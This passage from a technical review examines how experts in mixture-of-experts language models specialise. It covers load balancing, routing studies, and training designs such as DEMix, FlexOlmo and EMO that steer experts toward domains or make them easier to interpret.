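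L = L_prediction + λ N Σᵢ fᵢ Pᵢ

Here fᵢ is the share of the batch's routing choices that went to expert i, Pᵢ is the expert's average probability over the batch, and λ sets the strength of the term. If all four experts are used equally, N Σ fᵢPᵢ is 1. If the router treated every token like the one in the table, this value would be 4 × (0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.24) ≈ 1.76. Training lowers the value by reducing the probabilities of the busiest experts.

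A newer method adds a bias to each expert's score when the router chooses experts, instead of changing the loss. It then raises the bias slightly for experts that received less than an even share of the batch and lowers it for those that received more. Both methods control how many tokens each expert receives, regardless of what the tokens are about.

### The original plan

The idea of competing experts goes back to Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), who wanted a network to divide a task by itself. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, they objected to training experts on the error of their blended output, (d − Σ gᵢoᵢ)², where d is the correct answer, oᵢ is expert i's answer and gᵢ is its weight in the blend. With that error measure, each expert learns to correct the others' errors, and many experts end up working on every case. They proposed training each expert on its own error instead,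 using Σ gᵢ(d − oᵢ)².

Suppose the correct answer is 3 and two equally weighted experts answer 2 and 4. Their average is 3, so the first loss is 0 and neither expert changes. The second loss is 1 because it scores each expert separately, so each is trained to reach 3 by itself. Once one expert gets closer, the gating network (an early form of the router) sends it more cases of that kind, so the other can learn something else.

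Today's mixture-of-experts language models have returned to combining expert outputs. When the router selects more than one expert per token (k > 1), the model adds their outputs together and the loss depends only on the final prediction. Two experts that constantly correct each other's errors can therefore do as well as two that each specialise in a subject. Experts now compete only for places in the top k.

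In *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*, Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026) prove that a one-layer model can send each of several simple factual tasks, such as completing "Paris is in", to its own expert. They construct the weights by hand, so the proof does not show that training would find them. In their experiments on synthetic data, experts matched tasks much more clearly when the training objective rewarded this matching.

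### Words before topics

Early studies of large models mostly found that experts specialised in particular kinds of token. In ST-MoE, a Google model from 2022, some experts mainly handled punctuation or proper names, although the degree of specialisation varied a lot. "Mixtral of Experts", a 2024 paper on a model with eight experts per layer, compared routing across sources such as scientific papers and code. It reported no "obvious patterns in the assignment of experts based on the topic" and concluded that routing followed syntax more closely than topic.

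Mixtral may be a special case. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, suspect that its experts were initially copied from a trained dense model, which would tend to keep them similar. The OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3 papers did find that text from different domains used different experts.

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) repeated the Mixtral test on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which has 32 experts per layer and uses four per token. They routed about 10 million tokens from 16 sources and divided each source's share of an expert's tokens by its share of the whole collection. An expert that specialised in code would score far above 1 on code and near 0 on other sources. Some experts scored high on code or scientific papers, but most ratios were close to 1.

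### The same few experts in every subject

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for experts that are used heavily across most domains. They grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, into nine domains, such as mathematics, chemistry, and business and law. In every layer of three models, they averaged the routing weight that each expert received in each domain. They selected the experts that ranked in the top k in more than 80 per cent of the domains, then kept those that best combined high rank with steady rank. They call the resulting group a "standing committee".

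| Model | Experts per layer | Chosen per token | Committee size | Committee's share of routing weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | 1 to 3 | 15–44% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 1 to 4 | 20–71% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 1 to 5 | 14–67% |

DeepSeek-V2-Lite also has two shared experts that process every token. Its designers added them to hold common knowledge so that the other experts could specialise, but a committee still formed among those other experts. In all three models, the top experts for two domains overlapped heavily, with an average Jaccard index of about 0.87.

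These figures seem inconsistent with load balancing. In one DeepSeek layer, four of the 64 experts took 70.5 per cent of the weight, when an even share for four would be about 6 per cent. This is probably because Wang, Xu and colleagues measured routing at the last token of each question by default. Balancing counts all tokens, so a few experts can still dominate at one position. At the last token of a multiple-choice question, the model also has much the same task in every subject, which is to produce the letter of an answer.

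A second test used 1,000 web texts in ten languages, where this explanation doesn't apply. DeepSeek-V2-Lite still had committees of one to four experts in the reported layers, with 12 to 66 per cent of the weight. But the groups compared were languages rather than subjects, so the result doesn't directly repeat the first.

Blocking the committee in a single layer of the DeepSeek model cut the share of questions it answered correctly from 39 per cent to 12, 9 or 3 per cent, depending on the layer. The share with no answer rose from 3 per cent to between 36 and 38. The researchers did not block random experts for comparison, so some of the damage may have come from blocking any experts, not the committee in particular. In a small case study, the model repeatedly sent words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" to committee members but spread technical terms over many experts, which fits the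 older finding about syntax.

### Similar inputs get similar experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick start from the fact that the router only multiplies the hidden state by a matrix. Two tokens with hidden states x and x′ therefore have scores that differ by a limited amount:

‖Rx − Rx′‖ ≤ ‖R‖ ‖x − x′‖

where ‖R‖ is the most that the router can stretch any vector. They derive a tighter limit by treating separately the directions in which hidden states vary most. Nearby hidden states must get similar scores, but distant ones need not get different experts. In the four-expert example, (4, 2) is a long way from (2, 1) and still goes to experts 1 and 2. The pattern held in all five models they tested.

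This explains how routing can follow subjects, but it doesn't show that it must. Hidden states were less similar between a passage of general web text and a passage of mathematics than between two passages from the same collection, and so were the experts used. An expert for mathematics could therefore arise because mathematical text occupies its own region of the hidden space. This explanation depends on how the hidden states are arranged, and no one can yet say in general why they are arranged that way.

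More specific predictions about what experts specialise in often fail. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick took solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems, written by 60 different models, and ran them through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they listed the busiest experts, which together handled 80 per cent of the routing choices. The lists for solutions to the same problem written by two different models overlapped by about 60 per cent, roughly the same as those for solutions to two different problems written by one model. The overlap was much higher when one model had written repeated solutions to the same problem. Experts evidently respond to style as well as to the problem, but because all the text was mathematics, the test doesn't rule out experts that specialise in mathematics as a whole.

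Routing can also reflect what the model is about to write. In its last layers, gpt-oss-20b used almost identical experts to read an exam question and a passage on the history of Wimbledon. Its routing differed only once it was generating its answer to the question. Removing 20 of the 32 experts from each of the last two layers raised the loss on prompts by less than 10 per cent, but raised the loss on answers substantially. The researchers suspect that late layers prepare the opening of the answer, which in this model is nearly always the same. Anyone studying only prompts could conclude that most experts are useless, or that a few serve every subject.

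### How the router and its experts grow together

The router trains alongside the experts, so it does more than passively read hidden states. Ahrac and colleagues point out that when a token with hidden state x goes to expert i, the gradients for router row rᵢ and for each row of the expert's input weights are all multiples of x. The router row and these weights therefore accumulate updates from the same tokens. In OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B, tokens with higher router scores also produced stronger responses inside the chosen expert.

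To test how much of routing can be explained by similarity between hidden states, the researchers built a router with no learned weights. Each expert keeps a running average of the hidden states it has received, and each token goes to the experts whose averages are closest in direction to its own hidden state, with a bias added to balance the load. In a model with a billion parameters, this router balanced the load better than learned routers and predicted text only slightly worse. An expert's role may therefore be largely to handle a cluster of similar hidden states, which need not match any human subject.

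Training with a load-balancing loss makes the router's rows more similar. Ahrac and colleagues trained two copies of this model on about 50 billion tokens, one with the balancing loss and one with biases. The average cosine similarity between router rows, which is 1 for rows that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.57 to 0.63 with the loss and 0.13 to 0.32 with biases. The loss sends a gradient to every row on every token, so all the rows pick up the average hidden state.

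They take this as a sign of weaker specialisation, but the similarity alone does not prove it. A component that all the rows share adds the same amount to every score, so it cannot change which experts are selected. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick show, for a simplified balancing loss, that good balance requires such equal contributions. If all hidden states share a component μ, every expert must give μ nearly the same score, so that only the differences between tokens affect the selection.

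### Eleven clusters of topics

Lasy and colleagues tested whether the inputs routed to an expert share a subject. They used sparse autoencoders to break the hidden states into features, then estimated how much each feature helped an expert get into the top k. For each expert they kept the 20 features that best distinguished its tokens, assigning each feature to at most one expert. A language model described the features, and an algorithm grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters.

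An expert's 20 features would all fall into one cluster if it had a single narrow subject, and into 50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰) ≈ 16.6 clusters on average if they were chosen at random. The observed averages were 11.3 clusters in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. One expert in an earlier layer of gpt-oss-20b responded to injuries ("bruised", "blister"), to code and legal citations, to the ends of brand names, and to diodes and resistors. Another responded to instructions in the C programming language and to herbs and spices.

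One cluster per expert is a strict benchmark. Both models send each token to an eighth of the experts, so with even use each expert processes an eighth of all tokens. If the 50 clusters were equally common, even an expert that was as specialised as possible would have to cover about six of them. The count also doesn't show whether an expert's clusters are related, like anatomy and disease, or unrelated. Still, eleven is well above six, and combinations like bruises and diodes are hard to describe as one broad subject.

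Lasy and colleagues call this superposed specialisation, by analogy with neurons that each represent several unrelated features. An expert's features are less scattered than a random selection, so it does specialise, but in a bundle of small topics. If such an expert is active on Spanish text, or if removing it damages the model's Spanish, this shows that the expert is involved in processing Spanish, but not what else it does.

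### Why unrelated topics might share an expert

Their first explanation is low interference. Herbs and C code rarely appear together, so one expert can use the same neurons for both without confusing them, just as one unit could carry two rare features in the earlier calculation. Related topics appear together more often, so sharing neurons would cause interference.

The second is load balancing within small batches. Suppose a layer sends each token to one of four experts, and the training text covers chemistry, law, cooking and football in equal amounts. The table gives the balancing term N Σ fᵢPᵢ for two routers that, for each token, assign nearly all the probability to one expert.

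| Router | Batch with all four subjects | Batch with chemistry only |
|---|---|---|
| One expert per subject | 1 | 4 |
| Each subject split evenly over the experts | 1 | 1 |

On a large mixed batch, the two routers get the same balancing score. On a batch taken from a chemistry textbook, the first router sends everything to one expert and gets the worst possible score. Training on such batches therefore favours the second router, which might send acids to expert 1, metals to expert 2, and so on. The second router also has to split law across the experts, but the balancing term doesn't depend on which branch of law goes to the same expert as acids, so expert 1 may end up with unrelated topics such as acids, contracts, sauces and goalkeepers.

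Qiu and colleagues found some evidence for this explanation in 2025. Their models used the same experts for every topic when the balancing loss was applied within small groups of texts, but experts specialised when it was applied over a large batch. It is less clear that the explanation covers OLMoE, whose batches held 4 million tokens, enough for many subjects. It would apply only if training measured the balance over much smaller pieces of each batch.

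The interference explanation depends on features in the same expert sharing neurons. If most neurons inside experts each represent a single feature, as several studies suggest, putting unrelated topics in the same expert does little to reduce interference. Lasy and colleagues offer both explanations as theoretical arguments and did not train models to compare them.

### Experts with a job one can name

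Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, reach a much more hopeful conclusion. They first compared neurons in mixture-of-experts and dense models, using 12 models and 58 concepts from grammar, code, LaTeX (a typesetting language) and ordinary text. In the mixture-of-experts models, a probe on a single neuron often recognised a concept almost perfectly. In dense models, the probe usually needed several neurons. The difference was larger for mixture-of-experts models that used a smaller fraction of their experts per token.

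The comparison favours experts in two ways. The researchers reported the best result across all layers and experts, which gives OLMoE 1,024 candidates, while a dense model has one per layer. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it. Sorting tokens can by itself make neurons look selective, as inneratom-ai found using k-means.

Herbst and colleagues then labelled whole experts. For each expert, they found the 20 passages in which it added the largest vector to the residual stream at some token, and a language model wrote a one-sentence description of the expert from those passages. A second model used the description to try to tell ten passages in which the expert was active from ten in which other experts were. They scored its choices with F1, which combines the share of the passages it picked that were correct with the share of the correct passages that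 it picked. Most experts scored above 0.8 out of 1.

The labels describe small tasks more often than subjects. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, another continues the language of patents and court cases, and one in Qwen3 deals with Iranian provinces and districts. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts are "task experts". They grouped the words that experts promote into clusters, varying the number of clusters from 10 to 5,000, and found that experts in late layers deviated most from the average when there were the most clusters. But using more clusters generally produces larger deviations, so this is weak evidence that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects.

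Researchers wrote new sentences to trigger 30 experts in OLMoE. In most cases, the intended expert was among the eight largest contributors to the expected next word. On sentences meant for other experts, the router left that expert out 80 per cent of the time. The first result is informative, but the second is about what one would expect of any expert, since the router leaves out 56 of the 64 experts, or 87.5 per cent, on every token.

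Lasy and colleagues gave labels made by the same method a harder test. The test used 15 passages containing tokens routed to the expert and 85 containing none, and the 15 were not limited to those where the expert was most active. The scores below are averages over experts and layers.

| Description based on | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
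| The method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Up to 45 features per expert (RouterInterp) | 0.49 | 0.60 |

A judge that accepted every passage would score 0.67 on the balanced test and 0.26 on this one, so the earlier 0.8 and the later 0.31 are not directly comparable. The choice of passages also affects the scores, because an expert can have a clear job when it contributes most and do many other things the rest of the time. Cammarata's figures for neurons similarly depended on whether weak activations counted. The harder test is the right one for an engineer who wants to delete an expert, because the engineer has to consider everything that expert does. Even RouterInterp's long descriptions do only moderately well on that test.

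### Experts with one neuron

The smallest possible expert has a single neuron, which reads one direction of the hidden state and writes one direction back. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained a model of about 80 million parameters with 1,024 such experts in each of eight layers. They translated each expert's output direction into a list of words and inspected all 8,192 lists by hand.

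About 15 per cent of the experts were clear specialists, such as one that promotes "London", "Paris", "Berlin" and "Rome". Another 8 per cent turned one concept into another, 12 per cent absorbed very common tokens and debris, and 65 per cent were moderately polysemantic. These figures contradict Ternovtsii and Bilak's description of their experts as "monosemantic by construction", because an expert that writes in one direction can still be useful in several unrelated contexts.

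The clear specialists did affect what the model wrote. Blocking one expert for words about time lowered the probability of such words by 34 per cent on relevant prompts, and blocking one for places lowered the probability of place names by 23 per cent. Blocking experts for numbers and for linking words did almost nothing, because the router rarely chose them on the test prompts. Blocking random experts had no effect, but a random one of the 1,024 experts would seldom have been in use. Steering the router towards the expert for time words raised the probability of those words on 43 of 44 prompts.

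### Neurons inside mixed experts

If single neurons can have roles while whole experts look mixed, the boundary around an expert may be the wrong place to look for a subject. In November 2026, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026), examined the neurons in six models with text from chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. They scored each neuron by

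√(Σ (routing weight × activation)²) × ‖w‖

where the sum runs over all tokens of a domain and w is the vector that the neuron writes. They kept the top 6.25 per cent of each layer's neurons for every domain.

Two separate samples of text from the same domain shared 58 to 74 per cent of their top neurons, compared with 15 to 24 per cent for samples from different domains and about 6 per cent expected for random sets. The same-domain overlap could arise partly because both samples use the same experts. However, it was 22 to 40 percentage points higher than would be expected if each expert contributed the same number of neurons, chosen at random, so the same neurons within an expert also tended to matter for both samples.

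The top neurons differed by format as well as by subject. Multiple-choice questions and free text on the same content shared only about 35 per cent of them. Researchers who compare subjects in a single format miss this effect, and those who compare subjects across different formats may mistake it for an effect of subject.

Zhou and colleagues then looked at neurons listed for only one domain and compared each domain's share of these neurons in an expert with its share in the whole layer. If 10 per cent of a layer's single-domain neurons belong to medicine but 30 per cent of those in one expert do, that expert's enrichment for medicine is 3. On average, 13 to 23 per cent of experts were significantly enriched for a given domain, and they held 66 to 83 per cent of its single-domain neurons. These experts also received a larger share of routing choices on their own domain than on others, by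 4 percentage points in one model and up to 26 in another.

The neuron score includes the routing weight, so some link between neurons and routing is built in. The median correlation between enrichment and routing preference ranged from 0.37 to 0.67 across models. When the researchers corrected for how often the router used each expert, the range fell to 0.16 to 0.38, but the median correlation stayed positive in every model.

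### Which disagreements remain

Much of the dispute arises because the studies measure different things. A study of neurons can find specialisation by domain where a study of whole experts finds a mixture, because one expert can contain many medical neurons along with many unrelated ones. The router can preferentially send medical tokens to that expert, as the OLMoE team would expect, even if most of the tokens the expert processes are unrelated to medicine, as Lasy and colleagues would expect. The standing committees are compatible with both results, since they come mostly from one position in a multiple-choice question.

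Ahrac and colleagues and Wang, Xu and colleagues both think that the usual balancing loss works against the roles experts would otherwise develop, but they disagree about what those roles are. Ahrac and colleagues expect distinct experts, while Wang, Xu and colleagues expect a strong common core with specialists around it. Deciding between these views would require training two otherwise identical models, one with the loss and one without, and testing both by ablation on many subjects. The router rows in Ahrac and colleagues' two models are a first step, but similarity between rows doesn't measure what the experts do.

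Whole experts are a poor unit for removing a subject from an ordinary model. Only one of the six groups of experts that Salomone and colleagues ablated clearly qualified as a module. Removing the enriched experts that Zhou and colleagues found would also have side effects, because those experts hold neurons for other domains too. Deleting only the domain's neurons inside each expert should be more precise, but it would still delete the 15 to 24 per cent that a second domain shares. It would also give up the main convenience of experts, which is that their boundaries are known in advance.

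## Steering experts towards chosen or coherent domains

Ordinary training rarely confines an expert to one subject, so some designers push experts towards a chosen subject or role. These designers differ in how much they decide in advance. DEMix assigns every training document to an expert according to its source, while EMO uses only the boundaries between documents.

### One expert for each source of text

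In *DEMIX Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) replaced the learned router with a label for each document's source. Their model has eight experts in every layer, one each for court opinions, medical papers, computer science papers, Reddit comments, product reviews, general web pages and two collections of news. During training, every token goes to the expert for its document's source. All eight sources share the attention heads and the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input.

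Gururangan and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens, so lower is better. In the smallest model, the experts lowered average perplexity from 20.6 to 18.4. In the largest, with 1.3 billion parameters per processor, the average was 13.8 with or without them. Separate experts still helped with court opinions, papers and reviews, but the ordinary model did better on Reddit, web pages and one of the news collections. These sources are varied and overlap with the others, so they benefit from shared parameters. The researchers concluded that fixed domains are "too rigid".

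They softened the division after training by mixing the experts' predictions. The weight of expert j comes from Bayes' rule:

p(j | text) = p(text | j) p(j) / Σᵢ p(text | i) p(i)

Suppose only the medical and news experts are plausible and they start out equally likely. If the medical expert gives the passage so far four times the probability the news expert does, their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If they assign probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 to "vaccine" as the next word, the mixture assigns it 0.26. Mixing lowered the largest model's perplexity to 13.4, slightly better than the 13.6 of an ordinary model trained on equal amounts of each source.

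To test removal, the researchers switched off one expert at a time in the smallest model and compared the result with a model that had never trained on that source. The table gives perplexities on that source.

| Text | Expert on | Expert off | Never trained on this source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 |
| Reddit | 34.4 | 47.8 | 51.3 |
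| News articles | 18.9 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| Average of all eight | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

Switching off an expert removed most of what the model had gained from its source. About 29 per cent of the improvement in loss survived on medical papers, compared with 9 per cent on court opinions. The shared attention heads and embeddings had also trained on those sources, so Gururangan and colleagues do not guarantee that switching off an expert removes a source's influence. On news articles, the model without the expert did worse than a model never trained on them. This may be because the comparison models trained on old books in place of the missing source, and an expert on books may help with news.

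### Experts trained apart and then joined

DEMix trains all its experts in one run, so a hospital that can't share its records could not contribute an expert. Li's *Branch-Train-Merge* instead trains a complete language model for each domain, starting from copies of existing models, then combines their predictions or averages their weights. Branch-Train-MiX, from 2024, turns such models into a single mixture of experts. It copies each model's MLP blocks to use as experts, averages the remaining parameters, such as the attention weights, and trains everything together on the combined data. This training teaches the router where to send tokens, but it also lets every expert learn from every domain, so deleting the code expert afterwards would not guarantee that the model had lost what it learned from the code.

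*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) skips the joint stage. It starts from a public model with 7 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of web text. Each data owner builds a mixture of two experts, both copies of the public model's MLP blocks. One copy, the public expert, stays frozen, as do the attention heads. The other trains on the owner's text and so learns to work with the public expert. Every owner's expert trains with the same public expert, which helps the owners' experts work together later.

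The owner also trains one row of the router, which starts as the average embedding of a sample of the owner's documents. Joining the experts then only requires stacking these rows into one router. Training never compares one owner's row with another's, so the joined router subtracts a constant from each owner's score, and an owner's expert ranks above the public one only if its original score is higher by more than that constant.

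In a test with experts for mathematics, code and educational text, the joined model averaged 46.7 per cent over 24 tasks, compared with 36.9 for the public model. A version whose experts had trained without the frozen partner averaged 38.8, and scored 19.3 in mathematics, compared with 51.5 for the joined model. Experts trained in isolation evidently diverge too much to work together. Branch-Train-MiX averaged 40.0, but the test was unfair to it because Shi and colleagues could run its joint stage only on public text, to keep the owners' data private.

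Removal is much cleaner than in DEMix. Only one expert trains on an owner's text, so deleting that expert and its router row leaves the model that would have existed if the owner had never taken part. An optional last step weakens this guarantee slightly, because it tunes the whole router on public documents chosen for their similarity to each owner's data. Deleting the news expert from a model with seven owners' experts made the model worse at writing news and had little effect on unrelated tasks.

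This guarantee covers the owner's data, but the model may have learned about the same subject elsewhere. The researchers used a classifier to remove news from the public training text, yet the public model still scored 76.0 on writing news, compared with 80.7 for the full model. On mathematics, the public model scored 8.2 and the full model 48.5. Deleting an expert can remove only what its data added, which here was much of the model's ability in mathematics but little of its ability to write news.

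### Four roles borrowed from the brain

AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, assign experts kinds of thinking instead of sources of text. They copy each layer of a pretrained model four times, attention heads included, and a router sends every token to one of the copies. Each copy's role comes from a network of regions in the human brain:

- The language expert corresponds to regions that respond to sentences but hardly at all to arithmetic or music.
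- The logic expert corresponds to regions that work harder as problems get harder, as in difficult mathematics.
- The social expert corresponds to regions for reasoning about other people's beliefs and intentions.
- The world expert corresponds to regions active in memory and in imagining events.

Training has three stages. The first uses 3,055 examples with step-by-step answers. Another language model has labelled each phrase in these answers with one of the four roles, and the labels decide which expert processes and learns from each token. In the second stage, the experts stay frozen while the router learns to choose between them, using the same examples. The third stage trains the whole model on 939,000 general examples of instructions and answers. The only objective is to predict the next token, and no constraint keeps the experts in their roles.

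The experts seem to keep their roles through this last stage, although it uses about 300 times as many examples as the first. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested one model at intervals during the stage with questions written for each role, and the share of tokens going to each expert hardly changed. So the same kinds of token kept reaching the same expert, but that expert could still have learned other functions.

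Ablation after the third stage gives better evidence. Removing the logic expert severely lowered accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, while removing the social expert raised it slightly. Removing the language expert hurt performance on nearly everything, as expected, because the early layers send most tokens to it regardless of subject. On broader tests, some groups of questions depended on one expert and others on several. The logic expert's role is much better established than the social expert's, because none of the four main benchmarks mainly tests social reasoning.

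The researchers also used tests that neuroscientists use to locate brain networks to find the 10 per cent of units that responded most selectively. Units selective for demanding problems were mostly in the logic expert. Units selective for language were in the language expert in early layers but in the world expert in later ones, so the world expert holds some content outside its assigned role. The test for social reasoning, which had only ten pairs of examples, identified the social expert less well.

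The next table gives the average score on four reasoning benchmarks. The models in the middle column have the same four copies per layer and the same amount of training data, but no assigned roles.

| Starting model | Ordinary dense model | Four experts, no roles | Four experts with roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135 million parameters | 12.2 | 12.3 | 13.2 |
| SmolLM2, 360 million | 18.1 | 19.0 | 18.3 |
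| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 25.4 | 22.2 | 25.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 41.3 | 37.8 | 39.4 |

Assigning roles improved the four-expert design in three of the four cases. But in the two larger models, the experts with roles did no better than an ordinary dense model, and at 3 billion parameters they scored about 2 points lower.

A few thousand labelled examples can start a lasting division of labour, but the method also depends on copying the attention heads. With the standard design, in which experts are only MLP blocks, the roles formed in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model but not in the 3-billion-parameter one or in a 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 model.

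### A pool of experts for each document

Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, use no labels at all. They assume that the tokens of one document usually belong to one domain, and they make all of those tokens choose their experts from a shared pool. The router first computes its usual probabilities pₜ for each of the document's T tokens. The pool consists of the d experts with the highest average:

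pool = the d largest entries of (1/T) Σₜ pₜ

The layer then rescales the pool's probabilities so that they add up to 1, and sends each token to the k experts in the pool with the highest probabilities.

Take a layer with four experts, k = 1, d = 2, and a document of three tokens:

| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Ordinary choice | Choice from the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
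| the | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 4 | 3 |
| enzyme | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| binds | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.20 | | |

Experts 1 and 3 have the highest averages, so they form the pool. An ordinary router would send "the" to expert 4, which might handle articles in every kind of text. Here the router must send "the" to expert 3, with a rescaled probability of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Over many documents, the experts often chosen for biochemistry texts have to learn the ordinary words in them as well as the technical ones. A group of experts can then process such a text without the others.

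The full model has 14 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens. Each layer has 127 experts for the router to choose from and one shared expert that is always on. Each token uses eight experts, including the shared one.

Load balancing nearly made the method fail, for the same reason that balancing within small batches discourages experts from specializing in one subject. On a single document whose pool has 32 of the 127 experts, the balancing term is 127/32 ≈ 4 even if the router uses those 32 evenly, so training pushes the router to use experts outside the pool. Over many documents with different pools, the same routing can reach the minimum of 1. Standard practice is to compute the term over only a few documents at a time, which made training unstable. Wang, Bhagia and Min fixed this by counting how often the router used each expert across all the processors training in parallel.

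A fixed pool size caused a second problem. The next table gives MMLU scores from smaller training runs, with different numbers of experts available in each layer after training.

| Pool size in training | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 | 29.6 | 34.4 | 36.6 | 35.6 | 33.6 |
| Random for each document | 33.7 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 37.7 | 38.1 |

A model trained with pools of 32 experts did best with 32 experts and scored 3 points lower with the full set. Sampling a new pool size for each document, from the number of experts a token uses up to the full set, made the model usable at every pool size.

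The whole EMO model scored about 1 point lower on average than a standard model with the same architecture and data, though Wang, Bhagia and Min describe the two as matching. EMO scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on four of five groups of tests and 0.4 points higher on the fifth, MMLU.

### Looking for the same groups in a standard model

The standard model allows a direct comparison between discovered and induced modules. For each domain, such as biology or law, the researchers set aside some of the test questions, usually hundreds, and ran them through both models. They then ranked the experts in each layer by average routing probability and deleted all but the top ones. If ordinary training had already formed usable groups of experts, this search should have found them.

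EMO lost about 1 point with 25 per cent of the experts left, while the standard model lost about 10. With 12.5 per cent left, they lost about 3 and 15 points. A loss of 15 points would take the standard model from 42 to about 27 per cent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25. EMO with only eight experts per layer also worked out the correct answer when asked how much longer one boy slept than another, while the standard model repeated the number 2005.

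The search method, rather than the model, might have explained the result, so the researchers repeated the test with Easy-EP, a more compute-intensive method designed for choosing which experts to keep. It helped the standard model when many experts remained, but not enough to prevent a steep decline with fewer. For EMO, the choice of method made little difference, and in a separate test as few as five questions were enough to choose a good group. Fine-tuning the reduced models on the domain didn't close the gap between EMO and the standard model either. This is strong evidence that ordinary training had not formed self-sufficient groups of whole experts. It doesn't rule out smaller modules, such as the domain neurons that Zhou and colleagues found inside experts.

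Groups can still form late in training. In one test, the standard model was trained on its usual trillion tokens, then on a final 50 billion with document pools. With 32 experts left, it scored 38.8 on MMLU, compared with 41.4 for EMO and about 32 for the standard model without document pools. With eight left, it scored 32.1, compared with 36.1 for EMO. A short period of constrained training therefore recovered much of the benefit, which makes the method more practical for existing models.

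ModuleFormer (2023) was an earlier attempt to create usable groups without labels. Its training objective maximises the mutual information between tokens and experts, which makes it easier to predict from a token which expert will handle it. Wang, Bhagia and Min tried to reproduce it and found that their version did no better than a standard model and declined sharply with fewer than 40 per cent of its experts. One possible reason is that the objective also rewards sending every preposition to the same expert, and does not reward keeping a document's tokens together.

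The researchers clustered tokens from 12,000 documents by their routing probabilities to see what the groups in EMO contain. The standard model's clusters had themes such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles, while EMO's had themes such as health, US politics, and film and book reviews. This is partly a direct result of training tokens from the same document to use the same experts, so it is more informative that different documents on one subject also share experts. Among 24 human-labelled kinds of web page, most pairs of kinds had similarities in expert use above 0.6 in the standard model and below 0.4 in EMO, especially in later layers.

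EMO's small groups did worse than small models trained from scratch on MMLU's "other" category, which collects miscellaneous subjects. That result supports this reading, because a group that serves one domain well should do badly on a mixture of many. The researchers left this category out of their averages, which is reasonable as long as readers know that the small losses apply only to tasks with a coherent subject.

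All these experiments test whether a group is sufficient. Deleting the biology experts and keeping the rest would test whether they are necessary. They may not be, because each document's pool size was random, and for about half the training documents the pool held more than half the experts in a layer. Experts well outside the group that the search selects could therefore have learned biology from texts with large pools.

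### Experts designed to be readable

Some designers want experts whose contents people can understand, whether or not these match a domain. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) introduced MoE-X for this purpose in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*. They first studied what makes neurons readable, using small models trained on written records of chess games. The moves so far determine the position on the board, so the researchers could compare neurons' activity with a known answer. For each property of the position, such as which piece is on a given square, they found the neuron that best predicted it and recorded its F1 score. They averaged these scores over all properties to measure how readable the layer was.

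Wider layers scored higher. Layers with fewer neurons active at once usually did too, although the sparsest were not always the best. A layer with 16 times as many neurons as inputs scored 0.53, while a layer with the usual ratio of 4, read through a sparse autoencoder, scored 0.45 with a similar total number of parameters.

A mixture of experts is already wide, since it has many neurons in total, and sparse, since most experts are off. MoE-X goes further in two ways. Its experts use ReLU, which sets many activations to zero, and its router prefers the experts that will have the fewest active neurons. Computing every expert's activations to find out would waste the savings, so the router estimates the number:

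active neurons ≈ D × Φ(μ/σ)

D is the number of neurons in the expert, and μ and σ are the estimated mean and spread of their inputs for this token. Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If two experts each have 1,000 neurons, one with μ/σ = −1 would have about 159 active neurons and one with μ/σ = 0 would have 500, so the router would rank the first higher.

Yang and colleagues report performance comparable to that of dense models, better perplexity than GPT-2's, and neurons that are more readable than the features of sparse autoencoders. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so it is a weak baseline. The method also does not steer experts towards particular subjects. The router chooses experts for their sparsity, so an expert with readable neurons can still cover subjects as unrelated as herbs and computer code.

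Yang and colleagues note that earlier mixture-of-experts models, including Monet (2024), tended to have more monosemantic features, but that studies of them did little to explain why. Wang, Bhagia and Min group Monet and MoE-X with designs that make experts more interpretable or more varied without ensuring that a subset of the experts can work alone.

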